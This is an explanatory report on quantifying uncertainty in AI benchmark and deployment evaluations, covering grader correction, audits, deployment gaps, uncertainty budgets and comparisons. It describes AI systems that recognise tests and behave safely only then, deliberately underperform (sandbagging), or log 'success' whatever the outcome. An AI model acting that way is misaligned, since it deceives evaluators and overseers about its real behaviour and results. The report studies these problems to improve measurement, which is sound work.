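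A refined version of the method gives the automatic scores less weight when they are less informative. If ρ is the correlation between automatic and human scores, the best weight multiplies the effective number of audits by 1/(1 − ρ²). In the example, ρ² is about 0.31, so 100 audits give the precision of about 145, and the half-width falls to 8.1. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 for the grader to be worthwhile and considers a grader with a ρ² below 0.2 too poor to use. His software will not compute a correction from fewer than 15 human labels.

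The 70% in this example is the grader's score on live tasks. If the same system scored 75% ± 2 on a separate test with the same grader, the deployment gap would be −17 ± 9.1 points. Of those 17 points, 5 come from differences between the test and live tasks and from how people use the system. The other 12 come from differences between the grader's standard and the human one, so a developer who wants to close the gap would do well to start with the grader.

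*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. The audited and unaudited tasks must come from the same population, the grader must not have learned from the audited tasks, and the information the grader needs must be available for every task. The grader doesn't have to be accurate, because a poor one only makes the interval wider.

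Success records in logs can be worthless. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied simulated customer service and found two agent designs that logged "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome. With such a log, the uncorrected score would be 100%. The corrected estimate would still be valid, but no more precise than one from the audits alone.

### How audits go wrong

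The first assumption fails if, for example, customers allow audits only of their routine tasks. Song and colleagues warn that when the reason a label is missing is related to the unknown outcome, every method they consider gives a biased estimate, including a plain average of the human labels. Auditing more routine tasks wouldn't remove this bias.

Instead of sampling at random, evaluators sometimes choose to audit cases in which the AI system expressed low confidence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that this can miss confident errors, and that the estimate must account for how the evaluator chose the cases. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 logged tasks are low-confidence, with a true success rate of 40%, and the other 4,000 have a rate of 62.5%. The overall rate is 58%. An evaluator who audits 80 low-confidence tasks and 20 others, then averages all 100 results, will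 get about 44.5%. Weighting the two groups by their real sizes corrects the estimate to 58%, but its half-width is 17 points because only 20 audits represent four-fifths of the tasks.

Evaluators break the second assumption when they adjust the grader's instructions until it agrees with the audited cases and then use the same cases to correct it. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping and show that it makes intervals too narrow. According to Arawjo, tools for building AI graders rarely separate the cases used for adjustment from those used for correction. The correction still matters when the grader agrees closely with human labels. In his simulations of numeric scores, statistical tests on uncorrected grades produced the most false findings when agreement was "almost perfect".

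Even a good audit of a grader can become outdated when the agent changes. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, studied 20 pairs of successive coding agents on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with three AI graders. Correcting the new agent's score using the grader's error rates on the old one raised the error in the estimated difference between the two agents from 3.8 points to 19.5. Some of the increase is noise added by the correction, but the error rates had also changed, with graders accepting more failed patches from more capable agents.

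Correcting a grader's scores with outdated error rates can be worse than not correcting them. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of the old version's correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The new version's wrong answers are more convincing, so the grader accepts 40% of them. If the true success rates are 48% for the old version and 50% for the new one, the grader reports about 59% and 65%. Correcting both scores with the old version's error rates gives 48% and 58%. The true improvement is 2 points, but the uncorrected scores show 6 and the corrected scores show 10.

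Some companies monitor their graders by having them periodically rescore the same answers. Li points out that this detects changes in the grader, but not new kinds of answer that fool an unchanged grader. He recommends auditing the current version's outputs. His study uses test results as the standard of correctness, and human review of the patches is still to come.

An audit of 100 cases will also usually miss a failure that occurs in only one task out of 1,000.

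### Reweighting the test to match real use

An evaluator who can't check live outcomes may still know what people use the system for. The evaluator can then reweight the test results by grouping the tasks by type and weighting each type's average score by its share of real use, as pollsters do with age groups.

Suppose a test has 200 questions, and a model succeeds on 80% of the 150 short tasks and 40% of the 50 long tasks. Its test score is 70% ± 6.4 points. If short tasks make up 40% of real use, the reweighted score is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 40 = 56%. The interval widens to ± 8.5 points because the 50 long tasks now have 60% of the weight.

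The method assumes that, within each kind of task, live tasks are as hard for the system as test tasks and users judge success by the same standard as the test. It also requires an accurate record of the mix of live tasks and at least some test tasks of every kind. If short tasks in live use come with vaguer instructions, the system may succeed on 65% of them instead of 80%, and changing the weights will not reveal the drop.

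Choosing the wrong categories can make the adjustment useless. According to METR's note, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and an AI system's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a test built from paid freelance programming jobs. Reweighting that test by price would therefore hardly change the score, even if the system did much worse on a company's real jobs for some other reason.

### Gaps that researchers have already measured

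Evaluators can also predict a gap from gaps measured earlier. METR (2026) measured one by having four active maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 code changes by five AI systems, on 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change or ask for revisions, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written it.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, which the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided the AI systems' merge rates by this baseline, so that 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24.2 points below the automated score. The study reports several versions of the gap:

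| Version of the gap | Points below the automated score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for the human baseline | 24.2 | 2.7 |
| Adjusted, only systems that led when released | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| Adjusted, scikit-learn tasks only | 18.3 | 4.6 |
| Adjusted, Sphinx tasks only | 23.3 | 4.1 |
| No adjustment | 34.9 | 2.2 |
| No adjustment, accepting work rated over 80% complete | 23.8 | 2.0 |

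Maintainers who want to know how many AI-written changes they would accept without edits need the 34.9 figure, but the 24.2 figure is more useful for someone who thinks reviewers would also reject a lot of acceptable human work.

The standard error of 2.7 gives a 95% interval of 24.2 ± 5.3, but METR says this doesn't include uncertainty in the human baseline. That baseline, 68%, is based on 47 human solutions and has a standard error of about 6.8 points. Carrying this through the division adds about 3.3 points of standard error to the gap, which widens the interval to roughly ± 8.4. The wider interval still doesn't account for the choice of maintainers, and four people are too few to show how much the gap would vary across reviewers in general.

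The gap also doesn't measure what AI systems could achieve. The systems had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

Applying such a gap to a new system requires assuming that either the difference or the ratio between the two rates stays the same. METR's figures imply average rates of about 58% for passing the automated tests and 23% for merging, before adjustment. For a new system that passes 80% of the tests, the same 35-point difference gives a predicted merge rate of 45%, while the same ratio gives about 32%. The newest system in the study came out in September 2025, and METR found weak evidence that the gap was growing, by 9.6 points a year with a standard error of 5.5.

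With several measured gaps, the evaluator can calculate a prediction interval, which is meant to contain the next gap. Suppose four earlier gaps of the same kind were 12, 18, 24 and 30 points. Their mean is 21 and their standard deviation is 7.7. If gaps follow a normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval is 21 ± 3.18 × 7.7 × √(1 + 1/4), or about 21 ± 28. With 20 earlier gaps and the same spread, the interval would narrow to ± 17, but adding more gaps would never narrow it below ± 15.

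The calculation assumes that the next gap will resemble the earlier ones. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites an analysis in which the rankings of AI agents on six benchmarks had correlations between 0.32 and 0.85. If results carry over this unevenly from one test to another, a gap measured in code review may not hold for customer service. Published gaps may also be larger than typical ones. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) analysed 28 documented uses of AI in education, healthcare and software, and found that systems with strong test scores often failed to deliver reliable benefits. People probably document disappointing projects more often than ones that went as expected, so these cases are better evidence of how gaps arise than of how large the next one will be.

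### Field trials with developers

Field trials measure real use directly. In February, METR (2026) reported on two trials in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The table shows how AI changed the time per task, so a negative number means AI saved time.

| Trial | Change in time per task | 95% interval |
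|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI slowed the developers down in early 2025, when leading systems could complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own. Both results can be true, because a developer can lose time checking and repairing the work of a system that succeeds about half the time. Subtracting one result from the other wouldn't give a deployment gap, because the trial measures time and the benchmark measures success. According to METR's January note, converting a time horizon into a speedup would require detailed records of how long people spend writing prompts, waiting and checking.

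METR considers the second trial unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helps most, so METR believes the trial understates the time saved. The confidence intervals account for sampling noise but not for this selection.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reweights the results to account for missing developers and tasks, using assumed values for the groups that have no data. This raises the overall speedup from 6% to about 20%. The author deliberately chose values that favour a large speedup, so the 20% shows how much selection could matter and isn't a best estimate.

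Asking people is easier than running a trial, but less reliable. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The comparison is imperfect because the survey and the trial involved different people, and value is not the same as speed. Still, METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the trial.

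### Bounds for unfamiliar tasks

Sometimes an evaluator knows that part of real use is unlike anything in the suite, but not how well the system performs there. Suppose this is true of 20% of real tasks, and the system scores 70% on the suite. If it succeeds at the same rate on the other 80%, those tasks contribute 0.8 × 70 = 56 percentage points to the overall success rate. The unfamiliar tasks could add anything from 0 to 20 points, so the overall rate is between 56% and 76%. Economists call this approach partial identification.

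The range is 20 points wide because 20% of the tasks are unfamiliar, and a longer test can't narrow it. Sampling noise widens it further, so if the suite has 200 questions and its score is 70% ± 6.4 points, the range becomes 51% to 81%.

Additional assumptions can narrow the range. If we assume the system does no better on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones, the upper bound drops from 76% to 70%. This assumption is plausible for tasks that need skills the system lacks, but not if the suite's developers deliberately chose hard tasks.

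The bounds assume the worst case only for the unfamiliar tasks. If users are stricter than the grader and the system's real success rate on familiar tasks is 58%, the overall range is 46% to 66%. The true rate could then be 50%, which is well below the published lower bound. The 20% share of unfamiliar tasks is also an estimate. If an evaluator sorts 200 logged tasks and finds 40 unfamiliar ones, the 95% interval for that share is about 15% to 26%.

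### When the AI system recognises the test

Apollo Research (2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to tell testing from deployment and to adapt behaviour accordingly. A system capable of deception could behave well in a safety test and differently after release, which would make it look safer than it is. On a test of dangerous skills, it could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

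Suppose a system behaves harmfully in 5% of ordinary conversations. It recognises 60% of test conversations as tests and never behaves harmfully in those. The measured rate is 2%, and with 10,000 test conversations the interval is only ± 0.3 points.

If the evaluator knew which tests the system had recognised, discarding them would give the correct 5% in this example. But in general, discarding recognised tests, like discarding cheating attempts, assumes that the rest are representative. They might not be, because the tests that are easiest to recognise may be the ones that most blatantly invite harm. Without that assumption, if the system had recognised none of these tests, its harmful rate on them could have been anywhere from 2% to 62%.

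Evaluators often can't tell which tests a system recognised. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading the reasoning AI systems write out before answering. A system may recognise a test without writing that down, so counting the times it mentions being tested gives a lower limit on how often it recognises tests. IAPS also warns that competition may push developers towards systems without readable reasoning, which would remove this evidence.

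Auditing live cases avoids much of the problem because the behaviour occurred in real use, but some of the harm has already happened by the time of the audit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most serious risks arise while a company is using a system internally, long before its release. For those risks, the relevant live cases come from the developer's own use of the system. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, which would also let them examine the company's monitoring and controls.

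### A number or a written caveat

Some evaluators prefer to describe the gap rather than quantify it. A draft guide from NIST, quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), acknowledges that a statistical analysis may leave out factors such as prompt format and task conditions, and asks evaluators to qualify their claims. The Princeton researchers support this and would have evaluators also report whether a person checks the system's work, since 90% accuracy may be good enough for an assistant but not for a system that works alone.

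The argument for a caveat is that nobody can calculate the gap for uses nobody has observed. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from test results about other settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). A developer may also have thousands of customers, each with a different gap. A single interval meant to cover them all would look more scientific than it is, and readers might copy it without its assumptions.

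On the other hand, a caveat such as "Results may differ in real use" is equally true whether the gap is 2 points or 35. A hospital or software company still has to decide whether to use the system, and if the evaluator gives no estimate of the gap, many readers will treat it as zero. METR's code-review study shows that researchers can measure a gap and publish a standard error with it, although SWE-bench Verified scores don't include the interval from this separate study.

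The choice should depend on whether there are data from real use. A company with a random audit of its own logs should report the audit's result, along with the period and the version of the AI system it covers. In the earlier example, the company should report 58% ± 8.9 instead of widening the test's 75% ± 2 to include 58%. The widened interval would run from 58% to 92%.

A developer without such data for its customers should leave the test interval unchanged and publish any measured gaps next to it, with a description of the users and tasks they came from. Bounds such as 56% to 76% should also go on a separate line, because they have no confidence level.

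## Recording all the errors in one table

Suppose three organisations test the same AI system, and a company wants to know how often the system would succeed at the company's own work.

- Suite A: the system scores 70% on 400 questions. The publisher gives a 95% interval of 65.5% to 74.5%, which covers sampling noise only.
- Suite B: the system scores 62% on 100 tasks. The publisher scored the same answers again under several scoring rules and statistical models, and prints the range of results, 56% to 68%.
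- Suite C: the system scores 60% on 200 tasks. In the publisher's past comparisons, success in real use was 5 points lower on average, so it reports 55%. Its 95% range of 40% to 70% reflects how much the gap varied.

Each publisher allowed for a different kind of error, so the half-widths of 4.5, 6 and 15 points don't mean that suite A is more than three times as precise as suite C. To compare the three, the company needs an uncertainty budget, a table that lists every source of error in a result, its size and where that figure came from. The published intervals stay as they are. The company draws up the budget itself, because the budget depends on what the company wants to use the system for.

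### Seven things to record

The table needs seven pieces of information about each suite. If one is missing, a reader can easily count an error twice or enter it at twice its size. Most of the examples below use suite C, whose total standard error is 8.9 points.

| What to record | Entry for suite C | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Target quantity | Success rate in real use | A reader takes the 55% for a test score and subtracts the average gap again, which gives 50% |
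| Scale | Percentage points | On another suite, a publisher gives the standard error as 6% of a score of 50, which is 3 points, and a reader enters 6 |
| Sources of error in the interval | Differences between past gaps, without the sampling noise of the past tests | If the range did include that noise, adding 3.5 points for sampling would give 8.9 instead of 8.2 |
| Basis of each figure | Observation for sampling and the gap, judgement for the rest | Two suites have gap entries from the same analyst's guess, and a reader counts them as two findings |
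| Shift or spread | A shift of −5 points, already subtracted, plus a spread | A reader subtracts the 5 points and also adds them to the error, which gives 10.2 instead of 8.9 |
| Errors in common with other suites | Probably part of the gap | Two suites use one lenient grader that adds 4 points to each score, and a reader expects averaging to cut this to 2.8 |
| Type and level of interval | 95% prediction interval | A reader enters the half-width of 15 as a standard error, when the standard error is 7.65 |

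The third row is easy to get wrong because a past gap is the difference between two measured rates, each with sampling noise. Past gaps would vary even if the true gap never changed. The publisher of suite C removed this noise before calculating its range. If a publisher doesn't say whether it did so, a reader can calculate the total under both assumptions.

When nobody has estimated an error, the table should say "not estimated". A zero would mean that someone had looked and found nothing.

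### The rules that measurement laboratories use

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a standard method for this kind of table. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM) describes it, and all the major national measurement institutes have adopted it.

The analyst first writes the target quantity as an equation, which metrologists call a measurement model. For the company's question, it could be:

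success rate in real use = test score + correction for choices + correction for the gap

"Choices" here means the set-up and the statistical model together. Each term on the right has a best estimate and a standard uncertainty, the standard deviation of the probability distribution describing what the analyst knows about that term. If a kitchen scale shows 5 grams with nothing on it, the cook subtracts 5 grams from every reading but may still be unsure whether the offset is exactly 5. A correction can also have a best estimate of zero and a large uncertainty, as it does for suite A, where nobody knows whether real use would be easier or harder than the test.

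The GUM allows two ways of finding a standard uncertainty. A Type A evaluation uses statistics on repeated observations, such as scores on 400 questions. A Type B evaluation uses any other information, including a manufacturer's specification, a published range or an expert's judgement. These types are unrelated to suites A and B.

Type B evaluations often start from a range. If the analyst knows only that a value lies within *a* points of the centre, and treats every value in the range as equally likely, the standard deviation is *a*/√3. Suite B's range of 56% to 68% has a half-width of 6 points, so its standard uncertainty is 6/√3, or 3.5 points. An analyst who thinks the middle of the range is more likely might use a triangular distribution, which gives 6/√6, or 2.4 points. This lowers suite B's total only from 8.5 to 8.1 points.

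The two types differ in how the analyst found the size of an error, not in how the error behaves. For example, a lenient grader shifts every score in the same direction, but the analyst can still measure the shift by repeated observation, using answers that people have also marked.

If the errors are independent, their squares add up. For suite A, with 2.3 points for sampling, 3 for choices and 8 for the gap:

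total = √(2.3² + 3² + 8²) = 8.8 points

Adding the three numbers would give 13.3 points, which is too large because independent errors partly cancel. The largest error makes up most of the sum of squares, so even if suite A had unlimited questions, its total would fall only to 8.5 points.

This version of the rule applies when the equation only adds the terms. If a term has a multiplier, its uncertainty gets the same multiplier. Someone who predicts success in real use as 0.8 times the test score would enter 0.8 × 2.3, or 1.8 points, for suite A's sampling noise.

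If two errors are correlated, the sum under the square root needs a covariance term, 2 × r × u₁ × u₂, where r is the correlation between the errors and u₁ and u₂ are their sizes. For example, if suite A's grader were lenient, the score would be higher than other graders would give and also a worse guide to real use, so the two errors would push the result in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.5 between choices and gap, the extra term is 2 × 0.5 × 3 × 8 = 24, and the total rises from 8.8 to 10.1 points. A correlation of −0.5 would lower it to 7.4.

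### Can a judged error belong in the total?

Some statisticians would object to including the 8 points for suite A's gap in the same sum as the 2.3 points for sampling. The 95% in a confidence interval refers to repetitions of a procedure, but someone chose the 8 points by judgment after thinking about the company's work. The same person could have chosen 4, for a total of 5.5 points, or 12, for a total of 12.6.

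The GUM answers this objection by treating every entry, including those from data, as a description of what the analyst knows. The total then gives something close to a credible interval, with the analyst's judgements as part of the prior. The objection is still right that an interval that includes a judged error shouldn't be called a 95% confidence interval, and the table should show which entries came from judgement.

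Leaving the gap out is also a judgement. It would give suite A a total of 3.8 points, which is right only if the company is certain that the test matches its own work exactly. Hardly anyone who has compared tests with real use would claim that, so a rough figure of 8 points for the gap is more honest than an implied zero.

Evaluators can also check their judgements later. If their judged standard uncertainties are about right, roughly 68% of the true values should fall within one standard uncertainty of the estimate. If the real errors are typically twice as large as judged, only about 38% will. With ten outcomes, the expected counts are about seven and about four, so the check gives only weak evidence.

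An evaluator who doesn't want to assign probabilities can use bounds instead. Dominitz and Manski (2024) propose this for election polls in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*. They define the total margin of error as the square root of the largest possible mean square error (the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth). In the earlier example, 20% of real tasks are unlike anything in the suite, so the overall success rate could be anywhere from 56% to 76%. The midpoint, 66%, can be wrong by at most 10 points. Sampling noise on the familiar tasks contributes 2.6 points, so the total margin of error is √(10² + 2.6²), or 10.3 points.

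This works well when the evaluator knows the limits, as with the 20% of unfamiliar tasks. For suite A's gap, the evaluator knows for certain only that the success rate in real use lies between 0% and 100%. Setting narrower limits again requires judgement.

### What election polls show about missing errors

Pollsters can check their error bars because an election reveals the true value. Survey researchers use the term "total survey error" for everything that makes a survey's estimate differ from the truth, including sampling noise.

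*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compares 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 US state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The errors below are root mean square errors in percentage points. The last column gives the size of the other errors that would account for the difference, calculated by subtracting the squares.

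| Office | Actual error | Error from simple random sampling | 95% intervals that contained the result | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 3.7 | 2.0 | 73% | 3.1 |
| Governor | 3.9 | 2.1 | 74% | 3.3 |
| President | 2.5 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.5 |

Overall, the actual error was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what most published margins implied. Part of the difference arises because pollsters give some respondents more weight than others to match the population, but many ignore the weights when they calculate the margin. For some leading polls, including the weights would raise the standard error by 30%. Even if every Senate poll's standard error rose by that much, the expected error would be only 2.6 points, well below the actual 3.7.

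Shirani-Mehr and colleagues also found that polls of the same election tended to be wrong in the same direction, by about 2 points on average. Polling companies have trouble reaching the same groups of people and use similar rules to guess who will vote. A poll average therefore keeps most of this error however many polls go into it. Across all 608 elections, though, the errors centred near zero, favouring neither party overall.

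The same error can thus be a shift or a spread, depending on what the analyst is estimating. In one election it shifts all the polls together, while across many elections it looks like spread. Likewise, the deployment gap is a fixed number of points at one company but a spread across many. A company should subtract its own gap if it has measured it, or enter the variation in gaps elsewhere as an uncertainty if that is all it knows.

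The study lists four kinds of error that usual polling margins leave out, and AI tests have something similar to each:

- Frame error means that the list of people to sample from doesn't match the population, as when a telephone poll misses people without phones. A test has this problem if its pool of tasks omits part of the company's work.
- Nonresponse error occurs when the people who don't answer differ from those who do. In an AI test, the missing results may be tasks that crashed, or live cases that customers won't let anyone audit.
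- Measurement error comes from the survey itself, for example from the wording of a question. Prompt effects are the closest match.
- Specification error occurs when a respondent understands a question differently from the pollster. An AI system can also misread a task, or follow a description that asks for something other than what the grader checks.

Evaluators can't simply double their error bars to account for total error. As *survey statistics total margin of error ii (2026)*, a post on a statistics blog, points out, the factor of two found for polls overall doesn't carry over to other surveys. A small, carefully drawn random sample can have a lower total error than a huge sample of volunteers, even though its published margin is wider.

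The post explains this with a formula based on work by the statistician Meng. The ratio of actual to reported error is roughly √D × √(N − n), where N is the population size and n is the sample size. D is the average squared correlation between being in the sample and the answer given. For a random sample, D is about 1/N, so the ratio is close to 1 if the sample is a small part of the population. But in a population of a million, a correlation of 0.01 makes the actual error about ten times the reported one.

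Test developers often pick tasks because AI systems find them hard, which creates this kind of correlation. Doubling the sampling error also adds the least to the error estimate for the largest tests. If suite A had 40,000 questions, its sampling error would be 0.23 points, and doubling it would give 0.46, but the total error including choices and gap would still be 8.5.

### A version of total survey error for AI tests

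Messing adapts total survey error to AI tests and calls the result "Total Evaluation Error". The method estimates separate variances for questions, prompts, graders and repeated runs, and for combinations of them.

Published benchmarks account for few of these sources of error. Messing lists six well-known benchmarks, of which MMLU, SWE-bench and ARC-AGI account for none. AILuminate, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena account for the choice of questions, and AILuminate also uses several graders, but none of the six measures the effect of prompts or temperature. In one demonstration, where AI graders rated political ideology on a scale, 95% intervals contained the true value only 49% of the time when they left out these sources, compared with 93% when they included them.

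Messing suggests finding the largest source of error with a pilot of 30 questions, two prompts and three repetitions, which takes 180 calls to an AI system and costs less than a dollar. Estimates good enough to put in an error budget cost about $16. The company could cheaply replace the 3 points assigned by judgment to suite A's choices with a measured figure, though agent tasks that run for hours would cost far more.

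The method doesn't measure the deployment gap. Messing notes that a test of toxic language that leaves out coded hate speech will give a precise result for an incomplete set of cases. Total Evaluation Error can therefore fill the table's rows for sampling and choices, but filling the row for the deployment gap requires evidence from another source.

### The completed table

The company can now fill in the budget for its three suites. All figures are in percentage points, and the errors are standard errors or standard uncertainties.

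| | Suite A | Suite B | Suite C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 70 (published) | 62 (published) | 60 (published) |
| Average gap to subtract | not known | not known | 5 (published) |
| Estimate for real use | 70 | 62 | 55 |
| Sampling | 2.3 (from published data) | 4.9 (from published data) | 3.5 (from published data) |
| Choices | 3 (assumed) | 3.5 (from published range) | 3 (assumed) |
| Gap | 8 (assumed) | 6 (assumed) | 7.7 (from published range) |
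| **Total** | **8.8** | **8.5** | **8.9** |
| 95% half-width | 17.3 | 16.7 | 17.5 |
| Published half-width | 4.5 | 6 | 15 |
| Assumed share of the squared total | 93% | 50% | 11% |

The sampling entries use the usual formula for independent right-or-wrong questions, √(p(1 − p)/n). For suite C, p is the test score of 60%, not the corrected 55%, because the sampling noise comes from the test.

Suite B's entry for choices is calculated as if every value in the published range were equally likely. The range covers scoring rules and statistical models, but the publisher used only one prompt, so a complete table would add "prompt: not estimated". Suite C's gap is the half-width of 15 points divided by 1.96, which is 7.65 before rounding. The company estimated the other entries by judgement. It gave suite B a smaller gap than suite A because suite B's tasks look more like the company's own work.

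The company subtracts any known average gap before it adds up the errors. If it later learns that suites like A overstate success in real use by 6 points on average, it should lower the 70 to 64 and keep only the remaining uncertainty in the gap row. Widening the interval around 70 instead would leave the estimate 6 points too high.

The three totals are almost equal, although the published half-widths differ by a factor of more than three. Suite A's published error bar was the shortest because its publisher had left out the most error.

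The suites differ much more in the quality of their evidence than in their totals. Judgement accounts for 93% of suite A's squared total, so its 8.8 points is based mostly on the company's judgement. Suite C's total is based mainly on past comparisons. Halving every judged figure would reduce suite A's total to 4.8 points, suite B's to 6.7 and suite C's only to 8.5.

The table also helps the company decide what to do next. Adding questions would barely reduce suite A's total error. But in the earlier example of live auditing, 100 audited tasks gave a standard error of about 4.5 points, roughly half the total for any of these suites, without any need to guess the size of a gap.

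One more column should record which errors the suites share. Sampling errors are independent if the suites use different questions, but the errors from choices may be related if two suites use the same grader. Part of the gap is probably common to all three suites. If the company's staff write vague requests, for example, the system is likely to fall short of every test score. The company needs this information before it pools the three results.

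### What official guidance asks for

An evaluator who follows official guidance will report only some of this information. The main US document is NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced it in January 2026, the draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests, and analyse and report results. NIST also asked which terms the field should standardise.

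According to Princeton University's comment, the draft's statistical guidance covers two sources of variation that add together. Run noise comes from the random sampling of an AI system's answers, and question noise comes from the hypothetical sampling of test questions. The analysis may leave out variation from prompt format and task conditions. The guidance already draws on metrology through NIST Technical Note 1900, a guide to evaluating and expressing measurement uncertainty.

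In August 2026, NIST published a second draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2), and took comments until 6 October. It describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. ("TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The framework is meant to suit everything from simple statistical systems to AI agents. This flexibility helps organisations with unusual needs, but two organisations that follow the method could still produce results that are hard to compare. NIST again asked for comments on definitions, which suggests that the vocabulary isn't settled.

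The third document is *Best Practice* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in ten jurisdictions, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. Its one line on error bars tells evaluators to report "appropriate uncertainty quantification, such as standard errors, confidence intervals, or credible intervals", but doesn't specify which of the three to use, at what level, or which errors to include. Two evaluators could both follow it and publish bars that differ in length by a factor of two for the same data.

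The document's scope excludes interpreting results, testing agents, and testing how likely a system is to behave in certain ways. None of the 27 terms defined in its glossary is a type of error or interval.

Some of its other advice would help someone fill in a budget. It recommends running several trials per question, checking AI graders against human judgements, and recording the provider, settings and version of the AI system. It also recommends adjusting prompts on one part of a benchmark and reporting results from another, typically 20% to 30% of the questions. This prevents a score that looks good only because the evaluator tuned the prompt to the questions, but it leaves fewer questions for the final score. If suite A reported results from only 100 of its 400 questions, its sampling error would double from 2.3 to 4.6 points. The table should therefore use the number of questions behind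 the reported score, not the number in the benchmark.

A Canadian government post, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, proposes that almost all evaluations include confidence intervals that describe performance on similar questions, not only the ones in the test. Its example is a score of 83% on 100 questions, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. It separately warns that AI graders can skew results in one direction.

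ISED describes the confidence interval as the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the test with similar questions, which is closer to the definition of a prediction interval. The second score would have sampling noise of its own, so it would fall inside the first test's 95% confidence interval only about 83% of the time. A range meant to contain the second score 95% of the time would have to be about 1.4 times as wide. Recording the type of interval is useful because even official guidance can confuse the two.

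None of this guidance has produced a common taxonomy of errors. The two sources in NIST's AI 800-2 draft come closest, but they cover only sampling noise. In the meantime, researchers use several sets of names for the same errors. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, takes its terms from generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that gives prompts, repeated sampling, raters and questions separate components. A reader who wants to fill in one table from several papers has to translate:

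| Error | Wang | Messing | NIST AI 800-2 draft | Election polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question noise | data variance | item variance | hypothetical sampling of test items | sampling error |
| Run noise | prediction variance | residual variance between repetitions | sampling of completions | no direct equivalent |
| Set-up variation | not included | prompt and judge variance | prompt format and task conditions | measurement error |
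| Deployment gap | not included | domain coverage, not estimated | not among the two sources | frame error, mainly |

The matches are approximate. Messing's residual variance, for example, can also contain small interactions that the method doesn't estimate separately.

ISED expects evaluators to make more use of report templates and points to one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that wrote the AI 800-2 draft. It also warns that rigid templates could encourage gaming. A developer could game an uncertainty budget by judging its own deployment gap to be small, which would narrow its interval. A template could make this harder by requiring a name and a reason next to every figure based on judgment.

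## Comparing results from two suites

A company choosing between two AI systems may have scores for both systems from the same suite, scores for one system from two suites, or a score for each system from a different suite. Each case needs a different calculation and different information.

| Comparison | What the difference can show | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Two AI systems, one suite | Which system does better on questions like these | The same questions, set-up and scoring rule, and preferably the question-level results |
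| One AI system, two suites | Whether two estimates of the same quantity agree | The same target quantity, and knowledge of which errors the suites share |
| Two AI systems, two suites | Which system is better, after allowing for the difficulty of each suite | Other systems that took both suites, or questions that appear in both |

### Two AI systems on the same questions

Suppose systems A and B each answer the same 200 questions once:

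| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 120 | 30 |
| **A wrong** | 16 | 34 |

System A scores 75% and system B scores 68%. If the analyst treats the two scores as independent, the difference is 7 ± 8.8 points at the 95% level, so the systems might be equally good. A paired comparison subtracts B's result from A's on each question and calculates the standard error from those differences. The result is 7 ± 6.6 points, an interval that excludes zero.

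The improvement comes from the covariance term:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance measures how much the two systems tend to succeed on the same questions. Here both are right on 60% of the questions. If their successes were unrelated, both would be right on 0.75 × 0.68 = 51%. The covariance is the difference, 0.09, which lowers the variance per question from 0.405 to 0.225.

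Wang shows how much this matters on HumanEval, the coding test with 164 questions, for systems that score about 50%:

| Method | Smallest difference with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2–4 points |

Pairing reduces question noise and averaging reduces run noise, so using only one method leaves much of the other kind of noise. Wang also tracked two systems' scores on SWE-bench Verified as they trained from the same starting point. One was ahead throughout, but an unpaired bootstrap showed no meaningful difference. With pairing, the difference was 1.7 standard errors. It rose to 3.5 standard errors when Wang also averaged each question's result over five successive training checkpoints.

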